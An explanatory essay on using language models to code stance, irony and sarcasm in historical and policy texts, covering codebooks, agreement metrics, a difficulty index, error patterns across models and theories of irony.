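# How well language models detect irony and stance when coding historical and policy texts

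## Coding stance with a language model: terms and procedure

In content analysis, coders read texts such as newspaper articles, speeches or letters to a ministry, give each one a category label under written rules, and count the labels. A historian can use it to find out whether the press of the 1950s welcomed the computer, and a government department can use it to find out how many of the people who commented on a draft law oppose it.

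Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now do much of this reading. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) give two reasons in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*. Coding by hand is often costly, slow and inconsistent between coders, and a model needs little more than a description of the task in ordinary language. In *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) collected studies from 2019 to April 2025 that use language models to detect stance, and found a clear rise in their number.

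Stance is the position a text takes towards a named target, which can be a person, a thing, a claim or a proposal. The usual labels are favour, against and none. Stance is narrower than ideology, which *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) treats as a stable outlook with no particular target. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, defines stance as how the author would answer a given proposition. Under this definition, the right label is the one a human reader who knows the context would infer from the text. That standard matters for irony because a program can process every word correctly and still return a label that no informed reader would accept.

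### From an archive to a finding

A historian who has scanned ten years of a newspaper must first choose the unit, meaning how much text gets one label. A tweet usually expresses one opinion, but a leading article may express several on different subjects. Burnham advises splitting long documents into sentences unless they have natural segments, and cites an earlier comparison in which single sentences and passages of about five sentences performed similarly. Splitting can make irony harder to detect, because the clue that a sentence is a joke may be in the sentence before it. Missing context makes coding harder for people too. In Burnham's set of tweets and congressional newsletter sentences about Donald Trump, human coders disagreed on 19.5% of the texts that contained his name and 34.0% of those that did not.

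Next the historian names the target, which *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) requires before coding begins. The wording of the target can reverse a label. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) give the tweet "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" Its label is favour when the target is "legalization of abortion" and against when the target is "pro-life movement". A text doesn't have to mention its target. About 67% of the paper's tweets on abortion contained none of the words "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

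The next step is to write the codebook, the rules that define each label and settle doubtful cases. Human coders can manage with a poor codebook because they train together and talk to each other. A model has only the text of the rules, which is why Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, call the codebook an executable instruction set. One of their cases is a codebook for statements about European Union summits, with labels for claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. Its original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43.

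One clause in that codebook assigned statements that Europe "must" or "should" act to the descriptive label, while another allowed them to count as giving credit. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, labelled 70 of 172 statements descriptive, but human coders had given 29 of those 70 a different label. The label "none" in stance coding can be misused in the same way, as a default when the rules don't settle how to label a text. A text that takes a stance but is labelled "none" is a false abstention.

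Many codebooks are never published. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports finding none for most of the studies it re-ran. The researchers had GPT-5.5 draft a codebook from each article, then checked every part against the article themselves.

Researchers give the model the codebook in a prompt. This usually consists of a system prompt with the task, the definitions and the permitted labels, and a user prompt with the text to code. A prompt for coding stance must also name the target. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Omni on tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. One of their prompts asked for the tweet's sentiment, and another asked for its stance and named Biden or Trump. A researcher who uses the first prompt and reports the answer as stance has actually measured sentiment.

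A prompt with too little detail can fail in less obvious ways. Fang and colleagues gave a model ten conversations in which students set themselves study goals, and asked it to rate how specific each goal was from 0 to 2, without defining "specific". It scored seven of the ten a point higher than the human experts had. In one justification, it credited the student with a goal that was "measurable" and "actionable", which are different qualities from specificity. Rewriting the prompt eventually raised agreement from 0.222 to 0.894.

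To collect the labels, Fang and colleagues make the model return one permitted value in a fixed field, with room for a short justification, and set its randomness to zero. People also code a sample of the same texts by hand. The researcher checks the model's labels against this human-coded test set, so must keep it out of the prompt. Building a test set requires deciding how to handle hard cases. Mohammad and colleagues, for example, collected at least eight judgements for most tweets and kept only tweets on which 60% of the coders agreed, which removed 28% of the material.

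Finally, the historian totals the codes. A common summary is net stance, the share of texts in favour minus the share against. If 420 of 1,000 articles are coded as in favour of the computer, 300 as against and 280 as having no stance, net stance is +12 points. Each article coded as in favour that is really against changes the difference between the two counts by two, because it adds one to the first count and takes one from the second. If 30 articles (3%) were miscoded this way, the true net stance would be +6 points.

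### Stance and sentiment

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text. In a film review it usually matches the stance towards the film, but in political texts the two often differ, partly because people support a cause by attacking its enemies. Burnham's example is "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but against Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has a clear stance but no evident tone, since the voter may be enthusiastic or resigned. A message of grief over dead civilians is negative, but it may express support for Palestine or mourning for Israeli hostages, as *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) points out.

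Mohammad and colleagues measured how well sentiment predicts stance. People labelled more than 4,000 tweets on five targets, once for stance (favour, against or neither) and once for sentiment. The researchers then tested a hypothetical system that converted the human sentiment labels into stance, using the mapping that scored best for each target. On the test tweets it reached 53.1 out of 100 on F1, a score explained below, while a simple classifier trained on word and letter sequences reached 58.0. The sentiment system scored only 30.0 on tweets that expressed an opinion about something other than the target. The tweets are a decade old, but better sentiment-detection technology would not raise the system's scores, because it already used the human labels.

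The third label is also ambiguous. Their questionnaire let coders mark a tweet as neutral or as giving no clue to its author's stance. Fewer than 1% of the tweets were marked neutral, so the researchers merged the two options into "neither". Most texts labelled "none" in stance data therefore don't address the target, or don't appear to the coder to address it, and very few express a balanced view of it.

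### Irony, sarcasm, hedges and dismissals

Irony is saying something while signalling an attitude that differs from, and often opposes, the literal one. Linguists disagree about how the signal works. Sarcasm is irony used to mock a person or thing, though many datasets use the two words interchangeably. Sarcasm complicates sentiment coding in particular, because the speaker may enjoy mocking the target. Mohammad and colleagues therefore gave annotators a separate option for sarcasm, ridicule and mockery on the sentiment form, but counted it as "negative" in their analysis.

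Even careful methodologists can read an ironic text literally. To explain how a text supports a hypothesis, Burnham pairs a Trump tweet, "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!", with the hypothesis that Trump supports global warming, and concludes that the hypothesis follows from the tweet. It does if the tweet is read literally, but many readers would take it as mocking people who worry about the climate. For those readers, the useful target is the claim being mocked, that global warming is a serious problem.

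A hedge weakens or qualifies a commitment, as in "The Association could in principle support licensing, provided that small firms are exempt." That sentence is sincere, but a set of three labels can't record its condition. A dismissal treats the target as unworthy of serious attention without necessarily opposing it, as in "Thinking machines are a toy for professors." The codebook needs a rule for both sentences so that coders don't each invent their own.

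### "The electronic brain, we are assured, will soon write our sermons"

This sentence is invented, in the style of a 1950s newspaper. A literal reader takes it as a forecast that the machine will soon do skilled work. That is to the machine's credit, so the reader labels the stance towards it "favour". An ironic reader notices that "we are assured" attributes the claim to someone else and that the choice of sermons makes it absurd, so this reader chooses "against". A cautious reader notices the same words but will not judge the claim ironic from one sentence, and chooses "none" until the rest of the column is available.

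| Target | Literal reader | Ironic reader | Cautious reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | favour | against | none |
| Its makers | none | against | none |
| A law to restrict such machines | none | none | none |

When the target is the makers, the literal reader has no evidence of stance, because the sentence doesn't mention them. The ironic reader has a stronger case than before, because the joke is aimed at whoever gives the assurances, and a writer can laugh at a salesman's boast while thinking well of the product. The cautious reader would add that the assurances may come from other newspapers.

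All three give "none" when the target is the law, but an eager coder could argue for another label. The questionnaire of Mohammad and colleagues lets coders infer a stance from an attitude to something related. A writer who finds the machine ridiculous may see no need for a law, while one who resents a machine in the pulpit may want a strict one, and nothing in the sentence favours either guess. The claim that machines will soon write sermons would be the cleanest target, because the literal and ironic readers contradict each other on it and no further inference is needed.

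### Scoring the labels

Suppose the historian asks a model to mark ironic sentences. Human coders have found irony in 50 of 1,000 test sentences, a prevalence of 5%. The counts below are invented too.

| | Model: ironic | Model: sincere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders: ironic | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Human coders: sincere | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match, which here is (10 + 930) / 1,000, or 94%. A program that labeled every sentence "sincere" would score higher, at 95%, without finding any irony.

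The model scores poorly on the "ironic" label alone. Precision is the share of the model's "ironic" labels that are right, 10 / 30 = 0.33. Recall is the share of truly ironic sentences that the model finds, 10 / 50 = 0.20. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.25 here. For "sincere" the F1 is 0.97. Macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the two F1 scores, is 0.61, low enough to prompt a closer look. Weighted F1, which weights each label by its frequency, is 0.93 and again hides the poor performance on "ironic".

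Tai and Li had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sort short news reports on political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. On a development sample of 573 reports, the residual type, "Other", had the lowest F1, at 0.40; the next lowest was 0.60. Because "Other" makes up only 6.5% of the full corpus, its low score has little effect on weighted F1.

It also helps to check how a published F1 was averaged. The 2016 stance contest that used the tweets of Mohammad and colleagues averaged F1 for "favour" and "against" only, with no direct credit for a correct "neither". The best of 19 teams scored 67.8 when F1 was calculated on all test tweets together, and a program that always guessed the most common label for each target scored 65.2. When F1 was calculated for each target and then averaged, they scored 56.0 and 40.1 respectively.

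Chance-corrected measures adjust for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). In the table, the model labels 3% of sentences "ironic" and the human coders label 5% "ironic". If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be "ironic" in 0.03 × 0.05 of cases and both "sincere" in 0.97 × 0.95, giving an expected agreement of 0.923. The observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or 0.22. The program that always answers "sincere" has a kappa of zero.

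Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 2,000, of which 80 are "ironic", would differ. Here it is 0.077 and observed disagreement is 0.06, so alpha is also 0.22. Social scientists customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8.

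Kappa and alpha agree here but can differ. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa bases its estimate of chance agreement on each coder's own labelling habits, so systematic disagreement can inflate it. Alpha also handles more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales. In their example, five observers rated news articles on a challenger's chances, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally.

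All these scores measure agreement with the human label, which is sometimes wrong. Tai and Li read five to ten documents for each recurrent error before deciding whether it came from the model, the codebook or the human labels. In the Pakistan data, they found that near-identical reports of security forces destroying militants' houses had different human labels, so no model could have matched every label.

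The table of counts shows two opposite errors. In 40 cases the model gave a literal reading, labeling an ironic sentence "sincere". This error turns mockery of the electronic brain into enthusiasm for it. In the other 20 cases the model over-detected irony, labeling a sincere sentence as ironic, which can turn a writer's honest hopes for the machine into scorn. Those 20 are only 2% of the sincere sentences, but they are two thirds of the sentences the model marked as ironic. Reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose a new prompt tells the model to watch for irony, and it now catches 30 of the 50 ironic sentences but also flags one sincere sentence in ten. The number of literal readings falls by half, but the model marks 125 sentences as ironic when only 50 are.

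## How a model infers a stance, and how its errors change with difficulty

Coding a text as for or against something often takes several inferences. Mohammad and colleagues collected a tweet that reads "I think I am going to vote for Monica Lewinsky's Ex-boyfriends Wife". To code it for stance towards Hillary Clinton, a reader must recognise her in the description, which takes some knowledge of the 1990s, and then decide whether someone who describes her that way really means to vote for her. Another tweet, coded for stance towards Donald Trump, reads "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup". It never mentions Trump, but the researchers infer that the writer is probably against him, since he was in the same lineup.

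The Stance Inference Complexity Index (*SICI*; Niu and Zhang, 2026) splits stance inference into seven parts and scores each from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). A coder has to find the target in the text and decide whether the text is about it. The coder may then have to decode indirect wording and supply background knowledge and missing context, such as the message that a tweet answers. The remaining parts are choosing between defensible labels and inferring a stance from the text's tone. A serious mistake in any part can produce the wrong label.

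The table applies the seven questions to the invented 1950s sentence "The electronic brain, we are assured, will soon write our sermons", with the machine as the target. The scores are illustrative and do not come from Niu and Zhang.

| Dimension | Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target visibility | Does the text name the target? | 0 | It names the electronic brain |
| Scope alignment | Is the text mainly about the target? | 0 | It is about nothing else |
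| Pragmatic implicitness | Does the author express the stance indirectly? | 4 | Only the irony carries it |
| Knowledge requirement | Does the reader need background knowledge? | 1 | A little, about sermons and who writes them |
| Context dependency | Does the reader need the surrounding text? | 2 | The rest of the column would help |
| Label ambiguity | Could coders defend different labels? | 2 | "Against" and "none" are both arguable |
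| Polarity–stance gap | Does the tone differ from the stance? | 4 | A cheerful forecast expresses scorn |

These steps describe what the task requires. The researchers asked models for a label and recorded the answer, so their results don't show whether a model goes through the steps in this order, or at all.

### The difficulty index

A single formula combines the seven scores:

SICI = 0.65 × (mean score / 4) + 0.35 × (highest score / 4)

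The index runs from 0 to 1. The mean captures difficulties that add up, and the highest score captures a single obstacle severe enough to spoil the inference by itself. The mean weights all seven dimensions equally. In a pilot, hand-picked weights gave almost identical results (correlation 0.9996).

The seven scores for the electronic brain sentence add up to 13, so their mean is 1.86, and the highest is 4. Dividing both by 4 gives an index of 0.65 × 0.464 + 0.35 × 1, or about 0.65. Niu and Zhang put boundaries at 0.45 and 0.70, which places the sentence in the middle band, where they found models' behaviour unstable. If the target were instead a law to restrict such machines, the sentence would neither mention nor discuss it, so the scores for visibility and scope would rise from 0 to 4 and the index to 0.84, in the hardest band.

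Irony alone can move a text out of the easy band. A text that scores 4 for indirect wording and 4 for the gap between tone and stance has an index of at least 0.54, even if it names its target and needs no background knowledge.

### Errors on easier and harder texts

To test the index, Niu and Zhang had GPT-4o-mini score the difficulty of texts in two English datasets, without asking it to identify their stance. The first was the 1,249-tweet test set from the 2016 stance contest, SemEval-2016. The second was a 1,460-item part of VAST, which Allaway and McKeown built from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates to cover thousands of topics (*Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, 2020). Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o) then labelled texts as favour, against or none, using a plain prompt with no worked examples.

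In the two datasets together, 1,960 texts take a stance. Accuracy was 0.755 on the 1,069 texts with a difficulty index below 0.45, 0.605 on the 760 in the middle band, and 0.323 on the 131 at 0.70 or above. Random guessing among three labels would score 0.333. The paper doesn't name the model used. It was probably GPT-4o-mini, because that model's correlation between difficulty and accuracy, −0.243, almost matches the −0.2405 for the pooled texts.

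The kind of error also changes with difficulty. GPT-4o-mini labelled 81.4% of the tweets with a difficulty index between 0.3 and 0.4 "against". Between 0.4 and 0.5 its accuracy fell to 42.3%, the lowest in the lower half of the scale. The label "none" then became more common, rising from 16.8% of labels between 0.5 and 0.6 to 54.5% between 0.7 and 0.8 and 75.0% above 0.8. Many of these "none" labels were wrong. Of the 87 tweets in the hardest band that opposed the target, the model labelled 68 "none".

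A high share of "against" labels is partly to be expected, because most of these tweets do oppose their targets. Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, count 715 "against" labels among the 1,249 tweets, or 57%. GPT-4o-mini used the label for 61% of tweets between 0.1 and 0.3, only slightly above that share, and between 0.1 and 0.2 it was right 85.8% of the time. The 81.4% is much harder to explain this way, although Niu and Zhang do not report the true share for each band. The tendency to overuse "against" therefore seems to affect moderately difficult texts more than the easiest ones.

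Tone probably explains part of it. Human coders found negative language in 63% of the test tweets. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 labelled negative texts "against" and positive texts "favour" too often. Warning the models that tone could mislead them did not reliably reduce the bias.

Niu and Zhang compare the change from surplus "against" to surplus "none" to a phase transition. They grouped the tweets into 18 bins by difficulty and fitted both a straight line and three connected segments to the results. The segments left 70.6% less variation unexplained than the line did. Their significance test treats the two boundaries between segments as known in advance, although they were estimated from the same 18 bins. Accounting for this lowers the test statistic from 16.8 to about 7.2. A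 value that high would still rarely occur by chance, so the curve probably bends, but 18 points are too few to locate the bend very precisely.

GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini overall and made a different mix of errors.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Overall macro-F1 | about 0.61 | 0.737 |
| "Against" labels, index 0.3–0.4 | 81.4% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy, index 0.4–0.5 | 42.3% | 70.3% |
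| "None" labels, index 0.7–0.8 | 54.5% | 84.3% |
| Lower boundary | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| Upper boundary | 0.700 | 0.825 |

Unlike the smaller model, GPT-4o did not label four fifths of the moderately difficult tweets "against", and it was 28 points more accurate on those with an index between 0.4 and 0.5. On the hardest tweets, it answered "none" even more often than the smaller model. The paper interprets the higher upper boundary as a sign that GPT-4o switches to "none" only when tweets are harder, but the model already gave that label to 84.3% of tweets below the boundary. The rates at which it gives each label therefore describe its behaviour better than the boundaries do. The difference in rates also means that a historian who switches models halfway through an archive could create a false trend, since the smaller model labels some unclear articles "against" and GPT-4o labels them "none",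 which drops them from the count.

Whether "none" is an error depends on the dataset. In VAST, 250 of the 288 hardest items have no stance, so a model that answers "none" on all of them scores 87%. This is largely because Allaway and McKeown, whose coders produced only 350 neutral examples, made more by pairing comments with topics drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. For instance, a comment about medical websites was paired with the topic "home schoolers".

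The contrast is clearest for texts that neither name nor discuss their target (a score of 4 on both dimensions). On such VAST items, the model answered "none" 95.5% of the time, and 96.6% of the items had no stance. On 247 such tweets, it answered "none" 85.8% of the time, but only 50.2% of the tweets had no stance. The model behaved similarly on both datasets, but it was nearly always right on VAST and often wrong on the tweets. An archive of articles chosen by keyword could resemble either dataset, depending on how often the keyword appears in articles about something else.

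### Fifteen interventions on 187 hard tweets

Researchers often respond to such errors by improving the prompt. Niu and Zhang tried this on the 187 SemEval tweets with an index of at least 0.70. They list 15 interventions, but one is the plain prompt itself and another, evidence chaining, produced unusable labels because of a formatting fault, which leaves 13 alternatives. They don't name the model they used.

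None of the other methods beat the plain prompt, which was right on 58.3% of the tweets. Taking the majority among several answers from the same model matched that score, and adding passages from Wikipedia scored 57.8%, one tweet fewer. Breaking the target into parts scored 55.1%, and asking the model to review its own answer scored 50.8%. Showing the model worked examples and holding a debate among several copies of it each scored 47.1%, while a debate between assigned cultural camps scored 31.0%. With 187 tweets, each score has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the test could easily have missed a small improvement. The losses from worked examples and debates are too large to dismiss as sampling error.

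The plain prompt's 58.3% is much higher than the accuracy of 0.323 for the same band because the two figures cover different texts. The lower one leaves out texts without a stance. The 187 tweets include 87 against the target and 5 in favour, so about 95 have no stance. The published figures imply that the model correctly labelled 42 of roughly 130 stance-taking texts in the hardest band. Of those 42, 22 came from VAST, which leaves 20 correct labels among the 92 stance-taking tweets. The plain prompt got 109 of the 187 tweets right, so the other 89 correct labels must be on tweets with no stance.

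If the same model produced both results, it was right on about 94% of the hard tweets without a stance and 22% of those with one. A program that always answered "none" would have scored about 51%, which is higher than the scores from worked examples or either kind of debate.

The breakdown of GPT-4o-mini's labels by difficulty also conflicts with other reported figures. It lists 299 tweets with an index above 0.70 and gives an accuracy of about 38% on them, but the intervention test has 187 in that range. Its rows add up to 1,667 tweets even without those between 0.3 and 0.5, although the test set has only 1,249. The counts behind the three accuracies for stance-taking texts do match the datasets, to within a text or so. The percentages of "against" and "none" labels quoted above come mainly from the mismatched breakdown, so they are more reliable as a description of the pattern than as exact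 rates.

### Trading false attribution for false abstention

A model's choice between "none" and a stance depends on how well it separates texts that take a stance from texts that don't, and on how much evidence it requires before naming a stance. A prompt can change how much evidence the model requires without improving the separation. Telling the model to infer a stance even when the author only hints at one will help it find more real stances, but it will also assign stances to authors who expressed none, which is false attribution. Telling it instead to choose "none" unless the text is clearly about the target will reduce false attributions but increase false abstentions.

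Signal detection theory measures the separation as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of stance-taking texts that receive a stance label, F is the share of texts without a stance that also receive one, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With the plain prompt, the model gave a stance label to 19 of the 87 hard tweets that oppose the target (H = 0.22) and, by the reconstruction above, to about 6 of the 95 without a stance (F = 0.06), so d′ is about 0.75.

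A looser prompt might raise H to one half and leave d′ unchanged. F would then rise to about 0.23. The model would find about 44 of the 87 opponents instead of 19, but it would also attribute a stance to about 21 of the 95 other tweets instead of 6. If it assigns the correct stance to the opponents it finds, it would classify about ten more tweets correctly in all. A researcher who wants to know how many people opposed a proposal might accept the extra false positives, but one who plans to name individual opponents might not, because about a third of the names would be wrong.

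None of the tested methods struck such a balance. The debate between cultural camps returned "favour" 105 times, though only five of the tweets were in favour. Two other prompts returned "none" too often. One, which told the model to check whether the text was about the target, returned it for 142 of 154 texts (92.2%), although only 45.5% had no stance. The other, which asked for indirect inference, returned it for 232 of 299 texts (77.6%), against a true share of 56%. Such a prompt ought to make "none" rarer, and the paper's introduction describes it as doing that, so the effect of an instruction is evidently hard to predict from its wording.

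Shifts of this kind can still improve a total score. When the researchers used specialised prompts, chosen by difficulty, for 790 texts from their pooled data, macro-F1 on the whole pool rose from 0.592 to 0.630. They attribute such gains to correcting the model's overuse of "against". On the hardest texts, two of these specialised prompts did worse than the ordinary one.

Experiments on other tasks support the idea that prompts mostly move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied when 13 models refuse requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in the threshold for refusing, after setting aside the other factors, and 8% of the variation in how well models separated unsafe requests from safe ones. All 13 models refused more readily when prompts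 stressed refusal than when they stressed answering.

The other experiment is closer to text coding. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether AI had written each text. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% lowered the models' threshold for answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated share. A codebook containing a remark such as "most submissions oppose the bill" might affect stance labels similarly, though neither study tested stance.

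### How well the account holds up

The difficulty scores are the weakest part of the evidence, because a language model assigned them and no human coders scored difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 rescored 200 of the texts, and the three models reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.771, slightly below the 0.8 that social scientists usually want. Their agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all three share. If they all missed a text's irony, for example, the index would count that text as easy. A scorer that took the electronic brain sentence literally might give it a 1 for background knowledge and 0 for everything else. The sentence's index would then be 0.11 instead of 0.65, in a range where GPT-4o-mini was right on about 86% of tweets.

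Human coding supports two of the seven dimensions, target visibility and scope. Mohammad and colleagues asked people whether each tweet expressed an opinion about the target or about something else. Their 2016 classifier had an F1 of 75.0 (averaged over "favour" and "against") on test tweets about the target and 43.0 on those about something else. On VAST, Allaway and McKeown's 2020 model was right on 62% of stance-taking comments that never contained the topic phrase and on 71% of the remaining items. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (Akash, Fahmy and Trabelsi, 2024) reports that GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral models also had difficulty when a text did not name its target. These three results make it likely that both dimensions are real sources of difficulty. The two were also the strongest single predictors of accuracy among the tweets that Niu and Zhang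 tested.

The dimensions most relevant to irony have less support. Removing indirect wording from the index weakened its link with accuracy, which suggests that the scores for indirect wording add some information. The link grew slightly stronger without the gap between tone and stance, so the scores for that gap may be mostly noise.

The index is also a weak predictor of whether the label for any single text is right. Its correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.95 between averages for groups of texts, but these averages hide the differences within each group. Text length, vocabulary and the frequency of negation were much weaker predictors, with text-level correlations between −0.07 and 0.07.

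Researchers could therefore use difficulty to choose groups of texts for review, but they would miss many errors. Other warning signs also miss many errors. Sabbaghan and Caragea had Llama-3.3-70B grade the evidence for each possible label without seeing the label that another model had chosen. Across four datasets and three open-weight models, checking the fifth of labels that this method rated riskiest would have found 41% of the errors, about twice as many as checking a random fifth, but would have missed the rest.

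The account is also limited because the texts are short, recent and in English. The tweets on which human coders disagreed most had been removed, whereas a newspaper archive has no such filter. In VAST, agreement between coders on stance was low (an alpha of 0.43), so some of the model's apparent errors there may be mistakes in the human labels.

The models are old as well, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis by difficulty on those of late 2026. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it reports results for whole datasets rather than by difficulty. GPT-5.6 correctly labelled 78.5% of the 3,006 VAST test items as favour, against or neutral, and Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash correctly labelled 74.5% to 74.8%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these scores may understate what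 the models can do.

Their results on Chinese online conversations show more about the kinds of errors models make. GPT-5.6 was right on 74.7% of 2,584 items. It confused "favour" with "against" only 35 times, while 620 of its errors involved "neutral", the label for texts with no discernible stance. For Claude Sonnet 5, the counts were 101 and 609. Both models seldom confused support with opposition, and most of their errors were about whether a text took a stance at all. The published counts combine both directions of error, so they don't show whether the models more often saw a stance that wasn't there or missed one that was.

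Other work from 2026 suggests that better prompting can help. *MoPrO-SD* (Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues, 2026) used labelled errors to revise prompts, and the revised prompts beat the original in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection* (Sabbaghan, Zareian Jahromi and Caragea, 2026) had several copies of a model analyse a text from different angles, without naming a label, before another copy chose the label. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's macro-F1 on the SemEval tweets from 80.1 to 82.8.

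Neither study reports separate results for the hardest texts, so the gains may have come from easier ones. On tweets about COVID-19, which often express stance indirectly, the multi-agent method raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 69.8 to 81.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one target, keeping schools closed, on which the plain prompt had scored 38.2. The extra analysis may have helped the model work out which side of that proposal counted as "favour", which is a different problem from inferring a stance that the author only hinted at.

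## Irony and sarcasm in present-day texts

After recognising that a text is ironic, a stance coder must still say what the author thinks. Theories of irony differ on how readers work that out.

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how listeners recognise irony. In his example, a man whose friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival tells people who know the story, "X is a fine friend." The remark is so plainly false that he can't expect anyone to believe it, so his listeners look for a related claim he might want to make, and the most obvious is the opposite. Grice found a gap in this account in "Further Notes on Logic and Conversation" (1978). Two people see a car with a smashed window, and one says that all its windows are intact. This is just as false, but it is baffling rather than ironic. Grice concluded that irony must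 also express a feeling or a judgement, usually a hostile one.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson made that attitude central in "Irony and the Use–Mention Distinction" (1981). They argue that the speaker echoes a thought and shows that he finds it ridiculous. The thought may come from another person, from popular wisdom or from the speaker's own past, as when the betrayed man echoes his former trust in X. Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig, in "On the Pretense Theory of Irony" (1984), compare irony to acting. The speaker plays a foolish person addressing an equally foolish audience, and expects the real audience to recognize the pretense. One of their examples is *A Modest Proposal*, in which Jonathan Swift plays an economist who recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Nobody had suggested this, so it is hard to say whose thought Swift is echoing. Defenders of the echo account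 can reply that he echoes a way of thinking about the poor.

### Why reversing the words fails

Grice's first account suggests a simple codebook rule of reversing the literal meaning of any ironic text. The rule works for "X is a fine friend" but fails for much echoic irony. Suppose a letter to a public consultation reads, "I do admire a ministry that reads the letters it receives." The writer probably does admire such ministries, so the sentence is literally true. Almost nobody would mean the reverse, that they dislike ministries that read their letters. The stance towards the ministry is "against" because the writer is mocking the thought that this ministry reads its letters.

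The rule also fails, in a different way, on the sentence about the electronic brain and our sermons. Reversing it produces a forecast that the machine will not write sermons soon, which an admirer of the machine could also make. This removes the scorn for the assurance, which conveys the stance. *MITRE at SemEval-2016 Task 6* (2016) gives a real example from the climate debate: "Last time I checked, Al Gore is a politician, not a scientist." This is true as it stands. Reversing it turns Gore into a scientist, but the writer presumably means that he has no authority on the climate.

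A codebook can avoid the problem by asking coders which idea the author treats as foolish and, separately, what that implies about the target. If the mocked idea has no bearing on the target, the label is "none". Separate answers also help a researcher trace errors, since a coder can notice the irony and still misjudge what it is aimed at.

### The author's meaning and the reader's

A dataset can record the irony that authors intended or the irony that readers perceived. *iSarcasm* (2019), by Oprea and Magdy, records intention. The people who wrote its 4,484 tweets labelled and explained them, and a linguist then reviewed their answers. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017) also records intention, using 1.3 million Reddit comments that their authors marked as sarcastic. Other collections use hashtags. *SarcasmBench* (2024) compares models on six datasets, one of which counts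 tweets as sarcastic because their authors added tags such as #irony. When the researchers checked that dataset, they removed 7,804 tweets as noise.

Readers have to label perceived irony. For SemEval-2018 Task 3, a contest on detecting irony in tweets, the organisers found tweets through hashtags and had linguistics students label them. IAC-V1 and IAC-V2, the two collections of online debate discussed below, also contain readers' labels.

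The sincere texts in a dataset also affect how well classifiers score on it. *Reactive Supervision* (2020) reports that a classifier reached 70.3% accuracy on the paper's new sarcasm dataset and 86.6% on an older one. In the older dataset, the sarcastic tweets came from users worldwide and the sincere ones from users near Prague, so a classifier could score well by learning where people lived. Using those sincere tweets in the new dataset raised accuracy by 19.1%.

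A stance study aims to find out what the author thinks, so the author's intention is in principle the better standard. But the text may not contain enough to recover that intention. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) lists a post that reads "Would they take it back?" It is officially labelled ironic, but a human reviewer could not tell without context. Researchers can seldom ask authors what they meant, so most have to rely on readers and should report who those readers were.

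Two datasets, the English corpus EPIC and its multilingual successor MultiPICo, keep every reader's label instead of combining them into one verdict. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a contest on learning from disagreement, states that MultiPICo has 18,778 pairs of posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with 94,342 labels from 506 people, or about five for each pair. The dataset also records the readers' age, gender and nationality, so a researcher can check, for example, whether Irish and Indian readers see irony in the same replies.

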